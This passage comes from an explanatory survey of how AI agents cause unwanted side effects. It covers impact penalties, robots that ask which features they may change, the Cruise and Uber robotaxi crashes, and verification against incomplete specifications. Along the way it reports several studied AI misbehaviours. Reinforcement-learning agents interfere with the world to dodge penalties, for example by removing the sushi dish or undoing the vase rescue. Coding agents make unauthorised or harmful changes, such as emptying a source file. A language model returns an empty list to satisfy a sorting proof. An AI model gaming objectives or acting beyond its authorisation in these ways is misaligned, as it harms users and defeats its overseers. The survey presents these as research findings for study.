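Counting blocked goals or broken plans avoids this weakness, because splitting the dust into fifty facts doesn't change whether somebody can still put flowers in the vase. But the result depends on whether flower arranging is on the list of goals. As with dont-disturb, somebody has to write a list, although a list of what people might want to do is probably easier to write than a list of everything that could go wrong.

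A planner that minimises change also never refuses an order. If every route breaks the vase, the planner breaks it, whereas a dont-disturb constraint would stop the robot. The rule also compares only the first state with the last. Klassen and McIlraith give the example of a robot that goes out for groceries, leaves the front door open the whole time and locks it on returning. The open door adds nothing to the final count, even though anyone could have walked in for hours. They define an alternative that adds up the changes after every step, but leave computing it to future work.

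### Penalties for lost options

Researchers in reinforcement learning had already found another problem with minimising change. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that an agent penalised whenever the world differs from its starting state has a reason to stop anyone else from changing it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in a simulated sushi restaurant in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. Under some penalties based on the starting state, the agent took a dish off the conveyor belt before a hungry customer could eat it. Classical planning avoids the problem by assuming that nobody else acts.

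Penalizing an agent for deviating from what would have happened had it never acted can also lead it to undo its own useful work. Suppose an agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a belt. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. The agent therefore collects the reward, then puts the vase back on the belt to avoid the penalty. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues compare each action with doing nothing at that step only, and project both outcomes forward to catch delayed effects.

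They also changed what the penalty measures. *Relative reachability* measures how many states the agent has made harder to reach. If *s* is the current state and *s*′ the state used for comparison, the penalty is

(1/|*S*|) Σₓ max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

where *S* is the set of all states and *R*(*s*; *x*) measures how easily the agent can get from *s* to *x*. A change that the agent can quickly undo costs little, and breaking a hundred vases costs more than breaking one.

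This measure still depends on the choice of symbols. Take the vase and the fifty dusty tiles again, ignore the robot's position, and suppose that neither the vase nor the dust can be restored and that the measure counts only whether a state is reachable at all. Breaking the vase rules out the half of all states in which it is intact, so the penalty is 0.5. Disturbing all the dust rules out all but one in 2⁵⁰ states, so the penalty is almost 1. To minimize the penalty, the robot should again break the vase. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much people value being able to reach them, perhaps using human feedback. They also found the exact calculation impractical for anything more complex than a small grid.

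*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced *attainable utility preservation*, which replaces the states with a set of extra reward functions. For each function, the method compares the reward the agent could still obtain after an action with the reward it could obtain after doing nothing. A difference in either direction adds to the penalty, so the agent has less reason to gain power or avoid being switched off. The extra reward functions can be random, because an action such as breaking equipment tends to affect many goals at once.

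The method later worked in a much larger setting, a game with billions of states based on Conway's Game of Life. In the task where new cells kept appearing at random, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, report that their agent earned 111% of the reward of an agent trained without a penalty and caused 39% of the side effects. They also tested a simpler penalty that counted every cell that differed from its starting value. In the three tasks where little changed by itself, this penalty prevented side effects about as well as the attainable utility method, or better, though the agent earned less reward. In the task with random new cells, the agent with the simpler penalty usually earned no reward. This is good evidence that counting changes can work when little changes by itself, but fails badly when a lot does.

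Both penalties protect the agent's own options. Klassen and colleagues give the example of a tall robot that puts an object on a high shelf that it can reach but shorter agents can't. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes the same criticism.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses a version of attainable utility for one of five ranked objectives in an agent that should accept correction. In order of priority, the objectives are deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing the task. Attainable utility supplies the low-impact objective. The weights are far enough apart that, in the basic one-step setting, no gain on the task can outweigh a breach of the objectives above it.

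*Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) classifies a language-model agent's tools by the consequences of using them. It labels each tool as *pure*, *read*, *write* or *destructive*, and requires the user's confirmation before any destructive call. Sending an email counts as destructive, even though it adds only one message to a mailbox, because the sender can't undo it once the recipient has read it. Small models learned to follow such rules for the tools in their training data, but this carried over only partly to new tools.

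Others check whether the user authorised a change. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) defines a set of permitted changes for each of 201 office tasks. The agent can make any number of these changes, but any other change is a violation, however small. Of the runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% included an unauthorised change. The figure falls to 4.1% without the ambiguous requests, where any change the agent makes before asking a question counts as a violation.

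A third approach is to write a separate test for the harm in each task. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) does this for 150 coding tasks. Leading agents completed 95% of the tasks on average, but only 37% without causing the harm tested for. The researchers chose tasks on which earlier agents had caused harm, so these figures don't measure how often agents cause harm in ordinary use. In one task, the user wants a script that appends one file to another and can run repeatedly without adding the same text twice. An agent met this requirement by emptying the source file. It could instead have created a marker file to record the merge. Each solution changes one file that the user hadn't asked to change, so counting changed files doesn't distinguish them.

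## An office robot that asks which features it may change

A planner may be unable to tell a harmless change from a harmful one, even when the person who gave the order could do so immediately. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) let a robot ask that person which features it may change. Their simulated robot has to cross an office and turn off a switch as quickly as is safely possible. The quickest route dirties a carpet, and others involve opening doors or moving boxes, which might contain something fragile.

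The robot sorts the features of the office into three groups. It may change the *free* features, such as its own position, and must never change the *locked* ones. Nobody has told it whether it may change the *unknown* features, so it treats them as locked until the user says otherwise. This default is stricter than minimising change, and it can make the robot very slow or leave it with no plan. Asking about every unknown feature would solve that, but Zhang and colleagues reject this as unbearably tedious for the user.

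### Choosing the question

A small example shows how the robot narrows down what to ask. Suppose it has four routes to the switch:

| Route | Steps | Unknown features changed |
|---|---|---|
| Across the carpet | 6 | carpet |
| Move the box aside and go through the door | 8 | box, door |
| Walk around the box and go through the door | 11 | door |
| The long way round | 15 | none |

The robot first works out which features could matter. It plans as if the user had permitted everything, and the best plan crosses the carpet, so the carpet is relevant. It then plans with the carpet locked. The best plan now moves the box and opens the door, so they are relevant too. With the carpet and the box locked, the best plan is the 11-step route, and with the carpet and the door locked, it is the 15-step route. The other four combinations of locked features need no planning, because the plans already found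 cover them. If the office also has a filing cabinet that none of these plans would move, the robot never asks about it.

Next, the robot chooses what to ask, given a limit on how many features one question may cover. It judges each question by its worst-case regret, which is the most extra steps it could end up walking compared with asking a different question of the same size. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the user refuses but would have allowed the door. The robot then walks 15 steps instead of 11, a regret of 4. If it asks about the door, the worst case is that the user refuses but would have allowed the carpet. The robot then walks 15 steps instead of 6, a regret of 9.

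| Question covers | Steps saved if the user says yes to everything | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Carpet | 9 | 4 |
| Door | 4 | 9 |
| Box | 0 | 9 |
| Carpet and door | 9 | 3 |
| Carpet and box | 9 | 7 |
| Door and box | 7 | 9 |

If the robot may ask about only one feature, it should ask about the carpet. If it may ask about two, it should also ask about the door. Permission to move the box is useless without permission to open the door.

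Comparing every possible question takes too long in a large office, so the algorithm skips some. It finds that the carpet question fails worst when only the door is free. The box question would fail in the same case, so its regret is at least 4, and the algorithm doesn't need to calculate it.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 trials on a 6 × 6 grid with 10 randomly placed carpets. The robot incurred a smaller penalty for crossing carpeted cells than bare ones, so permission to cross carpets could improve its route, but there was always one route without carpets. The algorithm always found a question as good as the one from an exhaustive search, and found it faster. It also outperformed a greedy method that builds up the question step by step. The gap was widest when all 10 carpets were relevant and the question could cover four of them. When the question could cover nearly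 all the carpets, the method of choosing it made little difference.

Worst-case regret does not depend on how likely each answer is. Suppose the user would allow the robot on the carpet with probability 0.1 and through the door with probability 0.9. Asking about the carpet saves 0.9 steps on average and asking about the door saves 3.6, yet the robot asks about the carpet. A badly chosen question still only wastes time, because the robot never changes a feature without permission.

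A misunderstood answer can do more damage. Someone who lets a robot open a door may expect it to close the door afterwards. If the robot leaves it open, Zhang and colleagues note, a cat could escape. They suggest treating "may I leave this changed?" and "may I change this if I put it back?" as separate questions, though this gives the robot many more combinations to consider.

### When the robot has no safe plan

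The 2018 method improves on a safe route the robot already has. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) considers a robot that does not yet have one. The robot asks about one feature at a time until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists. If none exists, it stops and tells the user. It also starts with an estimate of how likely the user is to allow each change.

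In an office version of one of the paper's examples, a robot has two possible routes. Both go through a door, after which one crosses a carpet and the other requires moving a box. The user allows the door with probability 0.5, and the carpet and the box with probability 0.6 each. Asking about the door first takes 1.7 questions on average, because a refusal rules out both routes. Starting with the carpet or the box, where a yes is more likely, takes 2.24.

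The robot can find the better order for its questions by keeping two lists. The first contains the features that each route would change: {door, carpet} and {door, box}. If every set on this list contains a locked feature, no safe plan exists. The second contains the smallest sets of refusals that would block every route: {door} and {carpet, box}. If every set on this list contains a free feature, the robot has a safe plan. A simple rule scores each question by the share of a list that the answer is expected to rule out. A locked feature rules out sets on the first list, and a free feature rules out sets on the second. The door scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.75, and the carpet scores 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.5.

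In 200 trials per setting on grids with 10 to 14 carpets, this rule and a more elaborate version both came close to the smallest possible average number of questions. Both needed far less computation than working out the best choice exactly, which took about 41 seconds per question with 14 carpets.

### Harm that the robot has no question for

Zhang and colleagues assume that someone has given the robot its features and that the user understands them. A robot whose model has no feature for varnish will therefore walk across freshly varnished floorboards without asking.

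People can still object once they see the damage. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) use these objections to teach a robot a penalty for harm that its designers overlooked. They also criticise Zhang and colleagues' approach because it stops when harm is unavoidable, whereas a user may prefer a slightly dirty rug to an unfinished job. Saisubramanian and colleagues' robot puts the task first and reduces harm second. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) attributes this ordering to an earlier paper by the same three researchers. A number called the slack limits how much performance the robot may give up to avoid harm. If the best route scores 20, where lower is better, and the slack is 3, the robot may choose any route scoring up to 23.

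The researchers tested this approach in two simulations on 15 × 15 grids. In one, a robot pushed a box that could dirty a rug. In the other, a car could splash pedestrians by driving fast through puddles. The robot learned from several kinds of feedback and used a statistical model to extend what it learned to new situations. Corrections, in which a person stops the robot and names an acceptable action, needed the fewest examples. Asking for approval of randomly chosen actions also reduced harm substantially with 500 examples, provided the person rejected mild as well as severe harm. Demonstrations were less reliable, partly because they contain no information about places the demonstrator didn't visit. Answering even 500 questions would try most people's patience, and the experiments went up to 7,000.

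With this method, the robot can learn that a feature matters only if it can perceive the feature. When Saisubramanian and colleagues removed the floor surface from the box-pushing robot's description of the world, the robot learned less well. Without that feature, pushing the box over a rug looks the same to the robot as pushing it over bare floor. If a tenth of the pushes cross the rug, at a penalty of 10 each, the best single estimate is a penalty of 1 for every push, which gives the robot no reason to go around the rug.

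They also propose that the person rearrange the room. The robot shows a few of its planned routes, and the person might remove the rug or move a table. The robot then needs no symbol for rugs, but somebody still has to recognise the danger in the routes it shows.

### Corrections that fit no known feature

Feedback that makes no sense to the robot is itself a sign that a feature is missing. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, turned this idea into a calculation for a robot arm carrying a cup. When a person pushes the arm, the robot works out how the push affected the features it knows, and how small a push could have had the same effect. Its confidence that it understands the correction is

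β = *k* / (2λ(‖*u*‖² − ‖*u*₀‖²))

where *u* is the actual push, *u*₀ is the smallest push with the same effect on the known features, *k* is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and λ is a weight on the person's effort.

Suppose the robot knows only about the cup's height above the table, and choose units so that *k*/2λ = 1. Someone who wants the cup lower pushes almost straight down with a force of 5, when 4.9 would have been enough, so β is about 1. Someone else wants the cup upright and twists the arm with a force of 5, which happens to lower the cup slightly. A force of 1 would have lowered it as much, so β is about 0.04. The robot changes its objective less in response to a push when its confidence, β, is lower.

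Twelve people tested this method on a real robot arm. In half the tasks they corrected a feature that was in the robot's model, and in the other half they corrected one that was missing. When the feature was missing, the robot ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour than one that treated every correction as reliable. When the feature was present, the two performed about equally well. Participants noticed less unwanted learning with the method, but did not rate the robot significantly higher for understanding or completing the task. This is expected, because the method keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing from a correction but does not teach it what the person meant.

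The method can also fail to detect a missing feature. In an earlier test, people guided the arm so that the cup stayed away from their bodies, but the robot had no feature for that distance. Some of their movements happened to avoid a laptop too, and because the robot did have a feature for the laptop, it inferred with high confidence that they cared about it. Bobu and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as a robot's set of possible objectives grows, because one of them will fit almost any single correction. Adding features therefore makes any that are still missing harder to detect. More varied corrections help, but they take more of the user's time.

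Once a robot detects that it is missing a feature, it can ask a person to teach it. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot requests *feature traces* whenever its confidence falls below a threshold. To teach it to stay away from a laptop, the person puts the robot's hand above the laptop and then moves it away, repeating this from several directions. The feature should weaken steadily along each trace, so every pair of points provides a comparison. A trace of 39 points, the average in the paper's experiments, gives 39 × 38 / 2 = 741 comparisons. A small neural network learns the new feature from these comparisons, and the robot then reinterprets the correction it could not explain before.

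In three tasks on a real robot arm, this method gave a more accurate reward than learning from demonstrations, whatever the amount of data. Twelve people then taught three features in a simulator, with ten traces for each. The features they taught were slightly but not significantly worse than the researchers' own, and far better than random ones. All twelve had technical backgrounds, and almost all were men. The researchers also told them which features to teach, so the study doesn't show whether people can identify the feature behind their own objection. A feature such as "comfort" may be too abstract to demonstrate with a robot arm.

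### Language models and the cost of asking

Newer systems use language, which is quicker than moving a robot's arm. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) is based on the observation that people demonstrating a task may neglect a feature they care about. If the distance to a laptop varies widely between demonstrations, the person may not care about it, or they may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. The robot looks for features that vary more than they should if the person had been paying attention to them. It then tells the person which feature it is uncertain about, such as the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations.

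Twelve people gave a real robot such demonstrations under three conditions. When the robot named the feature, its score rose by an average of 0.021, where 1 is the full range of possible scores. The score fell by 0.018 when the robot asked without explanation, and by 0.016 when it first showed its current behaviour. These effects are small, but they suggest that hearing the problem named helps people more than watching the robot get it wrong. The robot always named the right feature in this study, so the result doesn't show how well it detects neglected features.

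The robot can ask only about features on the list of candidates that Merker and colleagues give it. In simulations with irrelevant objects, they use the language model GPT-5.2 to remove features that a typical person wouldn't consider necessary. This saves the user from questions about a fork or an apple, but if the model wrongly removes a feature, the robot will never ask about it. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) also assumes a list of candidates, which a language model may supply. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), the person names missing features through spoken corrections, which determine what the robot considers. Demonstrations then determine how much each feature counts.

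For software agents, testing whether questions improve the result is easier than measuring how much they burden the user. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) removes information from long tasks and gives agents a tool for asking about it. A simulated user replies with exactly the missing text. This user never gets tired, misunderstands a question or agrees without thinking.

In *Is That Clear?* (2026), real users reviewed the work of a language-model assistant that had asked them clarifying questions. They were least likely to flag violations in the parts of the task that the assistant had asked about. The questions may have made them more familiar with the options, which would also explain shorter reviews. Whatever the reason, a user who has said that the robot may open the door might not check whether the robot closed it again. The paper recommends that the system more carefully check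 the parts it asked about.

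## Driverless cars and the rule to pull over after a crash

Unlike the office robot, which can stand still until somebody answers its question, a car in traffic often can't stop and wait, because it may be hit from behind or block an ambulance. Engineers therefore give driverless cars a manoeuvre to carry out by themselves when something goes wrong. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, carried out such a manoeuvre while an injured woman was underneath it.

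The most detailed account comes from Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired. Cruise (2024) filed a copy of Exponent's analysis, with many passages blacked out, with California's utilities regulator. It also filed a law firm's report on how the company had dealt with officials. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timings from both documents.

### From the first impact to the final stop

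At 9:29 p.m. the empty Cruise car was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, a pedestrian entered the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her, threw her in front of the Cruise car and drove off.

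| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.7 | The software predicts that she will cross the car's lane, and the car keeps accelerating |
| −4.8 | Her predicted path and the Nissan's are consistent with a collision, but the software doesn't consider one |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.3 | The software classifies her as a pedestrian for the last time |
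| −0.25 | The software orders braking and steering because something occupies the road ahead |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts moving again to pull over |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between wheel speeds triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

In the second movement the car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

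Whether the car could have avoided hitting her is disputed. Exponent calculated that the car would have had to start braking the moment she landed in its lane to avoid her, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman gives more weight to the earlier warnings, since the software was tracking a pedestrian who had stopped in front of a moving car. The dragging leaves less room for argument, because Exponent itself judged that an alert human would have noticed some kind of impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

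### Why the car moved again

After a collision, the software estimated how severe it was and chose a response, based partly on the type of object it had hit. It distinguished motor vehicles and other large objects from "vulnerable road users", such as pedestrians, and treated anything it couldn't identify as a vulnerable road user. So although it no longer classified her as a person, it responded as if it had hit one. Exponent concluded that the lapse in classification didn't affect the decision to pull over.

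The location of the impact did affect the car's response. The software classified it as front, rear, left side or right side using tracking data from just before the impact. At that point the woman was so low and so close that the car's lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane, and the software recorded a side impact. A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop, but a side impact only required the car to pull over in the outermost lane.

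The car was already in the outermost lane, but the map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software rejected the spot and the car drove on to find another.

Both mistakes are labelling errors, in which the software misjudges whether an existing category applies. Correcting the first would have kept the car still, and correcting the second probably would have too. But none of the four locations describes a person under the car. Much of Exponent's analysis is blacked out, so the software may have had such a category. If it did, the category did not stop the car from moving off a twentieth of a second after it had halted.

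The missing category matters even when the labels are right. Suppose instead that a cyclist rides into the side of the car and falls between its wheels. The software correctly records a side impact with a vulnerable road user, and the car then pulls over with the cyclist underneath.

A camera on the car's left side had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. The car stopped dragging her because of a difference in its own wheel speeds. Her body resisted the car's motion, which made a wheel spin, and the difference put the car into a state meant for malfunctions. According to the law firm's report, it might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

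### The minimal risk condition

Pulling over was meant to bring the car to a *minimal risk condition*, a term from SAE J3016, the industry's standard vocabulary for driving automation. Koopman explains that it means a stable, stopped condition intended to reduce the risk of a crash. The risk need not be the lowest available, and the standard states that safety is outside its scope. Arizona's 2018 order on driverless testing similarly defined the condition as a "reasonably safe state", such as a complete stop, after the automated system fails.

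Cruise had a scale of five degraded states for choosing how to stop after a malfunction. In the third, the car could still pull over. In the fourth, it would slow gradually while avoiding places such as intersections, and in the fifth it would stop quickly in its lane. The scale measured how well the car could still drive. It didn't cover what a working car might do to somebody beside or beneath it. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash.

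Pulling over was a reasonable default, since in most minor collisions a car that clears the lane probably makes everyone safer. Robotaxis that stopped in traffic had also drawn heavy criticism in San Francisco, and Koopman suggests that this may have influenced the design. The default did harm because the software treated moving 20 feet as harmless unless one of its categories indicated otherwise.

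To choose a cautious default, the software therefore needs categories that distinguish one crash situation from another. A planner can be cautious by leaving unmentioned features unchanged, but this gives a car little guidance after a crash, because staying obstructs the road and moving may injure someone. Staying is safer if a person is under the car, but more dangerous if the car is on a railway crossing.

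The choice of category also determines what happens when the sensors fail. Here are two possible rules for a car that has crashed:

G((crashed ∧ under) → ¬moving)

G((crashed ∧ ¬clear) → ¬moving)

One rule forbids the car to move if the software detects a person underneath. A second forbids it to move until something has confirmed that nobody is there. In San Francisco the software didn't recognise the woman under the car, so the first rule would have let the car pull over. The second would have kept it still, because nothing had confirmed that the space was empty.

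Koopman recommends something close to the second rule, that the car should not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous, including anyone who might be underneath. This would leave some cars blocking a lane after a harmless bump. In this case the delay would have been short, because Cruise's remote operators in Arizona had live video and sound within five seconds of the impact. According to interview notes, one operator saw the pedestrian "flung onto hood" and another saw the car already pulling over. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that waiting for remote confirmation could have prevented the dragging entirely. A car with no connection to its operators would need another rule, and so would one stopped on a railway crossing.

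### What the recall changed

A month after the crash, Cruise recalled the collision-detection software in all 950 of its driverless systems. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in its path, a car could pull over when it should stay still. The company said the updated software would have kept the car stationary on 2 October, but the filing doesn't explain how. Cruise may have improved the estimate of where an impact occurred, or it may have added a category for people under the car, and only the new category would help the cyclist in the example above.

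Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over 5 million miles in total, so the expected number of such collisions was between 0.05 and 0.5. The company could therefore easily have kept testing on public roads without discovering the problem.

Cruise would have had to foresee the situation instead, and some of its staff thought that this was too much to ask. The law firm's report quotes them using terms such as "unrealistic" and "insane hypothetical" about tracking a pedestrian through such an impact. Koopman replies that developers' opinions about which scenarios are reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering. Even if nobody would have predicted this exact sequence, a person under a car after a collision is arguably an ordinary thing to plan for.

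There was little chance to see whether the update worked. By the time the federal road safety regulator closed its investigation in January 2025, Cruise had ceased operations and none of its driving software was in use on public roads, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025).

### A pedestrian with no predicted destination

Driving software that doesn't account for how people might behave can be as dangerous as software with a type of object missing from its list. On the evening of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, a test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road where there was no crosswalk. A human operator sat at the wheel, but the software was driving. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed what the software recorded.

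| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
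| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal typical of its class. For example, it normally assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of following that lane. It assigned no goal to an object classed as "other" and treated it as stationary. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's past positions. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, each either standing still or travelling along the road.

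The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and doing so would have helped only partly, because it also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could have predicted that she would cross only from her observed speed, and only if it had classified her as a pedestrian continuously. The board wrote that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The Tempe crash therefore involved both a labelling error and a missing category, and the rule that discarded her past positions made both worse.

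A correct prediction would have left enough time to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact the car was about 243 feet away, travelling at 44.8 mph. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, building up to that rate over 1.4 seconds. If the brakes had responded without delay, the car would have stopped in about 140 feet.

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when stopping in time would already have required harder braking than it allowed. To avoid violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms, it waited one second before braking so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but it didn't alert the operator when that second began. It was also designed not to brake hard just to soften a crash it couldn't prevent, so when the second was up it sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gradually. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.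 Like Cruise's default of moving, Uber's default of waiting guarded against one danger by ignoring another.

The board found that the probable cause was that the operator, distracted by her phone, failed to watch the road. It also found that the pedestrian had broken Arizona law by crossing where she did, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement. But it did not accept her offence as an excuse for the software. Anyone testing in a city should expect people to cross outside crosswalks, and the board concluded that Uber had not adequately managed that risk.

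Uber knew about the risk. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators reported occasionally meeting people who crossed between intersections. Uber trained the operators for such encounters, but its software had no category for these pedestrians. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when it reclassifies the object, and to brake as hard as it is allowed to even when braking can only reduce the force of a collision.

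### A crosswalk law as a formula

Some researchers have tried to write traffic rules for driverless cars in temporal logic. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) did this for dual carriageways in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* and evaluated the formulas on a public dataset. They describe the traffic laws as fuzzy and poorly defined. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) cites similar work on interstate highways and intersections.

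A law that bears on the San Francisco crash shows what the translation involves. Section 21950(c) of the California Vehicle Code tells a driver approaching a pedestrian in a marked or unmarked crosswalk to exercise all due care, and to slow down or take any other action necessary for the pedestrian's safety. Leaving aside "all due care", one way to write this in linear temporal logic is

G((approaching ∧ in_crosswalk) → (slowing ∨ safeguarding))

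| Proposition | True when |
|---|---|
| approaching | The car is getting closer to a pedestrian |
| in_crosswalk | That pedestrian is in a marked or unmarked crosswalk |
| slowing | The car's speed is falling |
| safeguarding | The driver is doing something else that the pedestrian's safety requires |

An engineer could write tests for the first three, given good sensors and a map. The last one is difficult because it refers to whatever safety requires, so the programmer has to specify a judgement that the rule left to the driver.

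Without *safeguarding*, the Cruise car broke the rule before anyone was hurt. It sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph during the 2.6 seconds the pedestrian took to cross its lane, which Koopman considers a potential violation of the law. It accelerated because a learned model predicted she would be out of the way by the time the car arrived. If a designer had replaced *in_crosswalk* with a proposition meaning "the pedestrian will be in the car's path when it gets there", the car would have satisfied the formula while accelerating towards her.

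Human drivers break crosswalk laws too. The police cited the Nissan's driver under another part of the same section, which requires drivers to yield to pedestrians who are crossing.

The formula covers neither of the situations in which the software failed. In Tempe, *in_crosswalk* would have been false throughout, so a car could have satisfied the formula until the collision. In San Francisco, the car was no longer *approaching* the woman once she was underneath it, so dragging her would not have violated the formula either. A legislator would not have wanted either outcome, but this clause concerns drivers approaching a crosswalk, and other laws and common sense are supposed to cover the rest.

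Neither the Cruise car nor the Uber car used temporal logic formulas like these, so the crashes are not evidence against temporal logic itself. Cruise's software combined a learned prediction model with a protocol for responding to collisions, and Uber's predicted an object's path from its class and goals. The crashes resemble the earlier cases because both programs also worked with a fixed set of categories, and a formula restricted to the same categories would have had the same gaps.

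### Waymo and the closed freeway

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, from the state's freeways. The restriction became public six days later. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The department also cited an incident involving highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes a video of a Waymo car trying to pass a police traffic break, in which officers hold back the traffic behind them.

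The department called the repeated entries into construction zones an imminent hazard to public safety because they contain workers and equipment. The restriction will stay until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. The company also stopped freeway rides in its other markets. It had been offering them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

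The published facts describe where Waymo's cars went, but not what the software detected or how it classified the closure, so they don't establish whether the software lacked a category for construction zones or misapplied one. It probably had one, because similar incidents on 18 May had already led to a restriction and corrective steps. The software may have failed to recognise this closure as a construction zone, which would be a labelling error. It may also have recognised the closure and planned a route through it anyway, in which case the fault lay in the rules for using the category.

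A missing category is a more plausible explanation for the traffic break, because a few patrol cars can close a road without cones, barriers or signs. But this too is a guess until Waymo or the department publishes the cars' records. The right repair depends on the cause. Better cone detection would not help a car that has no category for a police escort holding back traffic. If the car recognises a closure and drives in anyway, adding a category would not fix the problem. A car that detects its mistake only after entering also needs a suitable default response, because stopping at once could leave it in the path of construction machinery.

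## Programs proved correct against an incomplete specification

Formal verification uses a computer-checked proof to show that a program meets its specification on every permitted input, including inputs that tests would miss. If a verified program still does something unwanted, the fault lies in the specification, the assumptions behind the proof or the checking tools.

A specification of this kind usually has a precondition, which the input must meet, and a postcondition, which the output must meet. Suppose a programmer wants a routine that sorts a list of numbers. Calling the output *b*, the programmer writes the postcondition

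for all positions *i* < *j*, *b*[*i*] ≤ *b*[*j*]

or in words, "no item is larger than one that comes after it". A routine that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list has no two items in the wrong order. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, give an example in which a language model did just that when the task was to sort a list and remove duplicates.

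The missing condition is that the output must contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. The count matters because a routine that turns 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 keeps every value but loses an item. Together, the two conditions allow only one output for any list of numbers.

The programmer had symbols for both lists from the start, so the original mistake was a formula error. There is also a vocabulary gap, because conditions on the input and output can't describe running time or memory. A routine that tries every ordering of the list until it finds a sorted one satisfies the complete postcondition. A list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings, so at a billion orderings a second the routine could take 77 years. Many verifiers also require a proof that the program eventually stops, but this routine meets that requirement too.

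### Bugs around the proof

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three systems whose developers had proved them correct, and found 16 (*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, 2017). The systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, each keep copies of the same data on several servers so that the service survives a crash. The researchers read the code, ran it with simulated network and disk faults, and checked whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others.

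| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The shim layer, which connects the proved code to the network, the disk and clients | 11 | A server erases its old snapshot of the data before it has safely written the new one, so a crash in between loses data |
| The specification | 2 | A check on a client program tests a condition that is always true at that point |
| The verification tools | 3 | If the prover crashes, a build tool reports that the program has passed |

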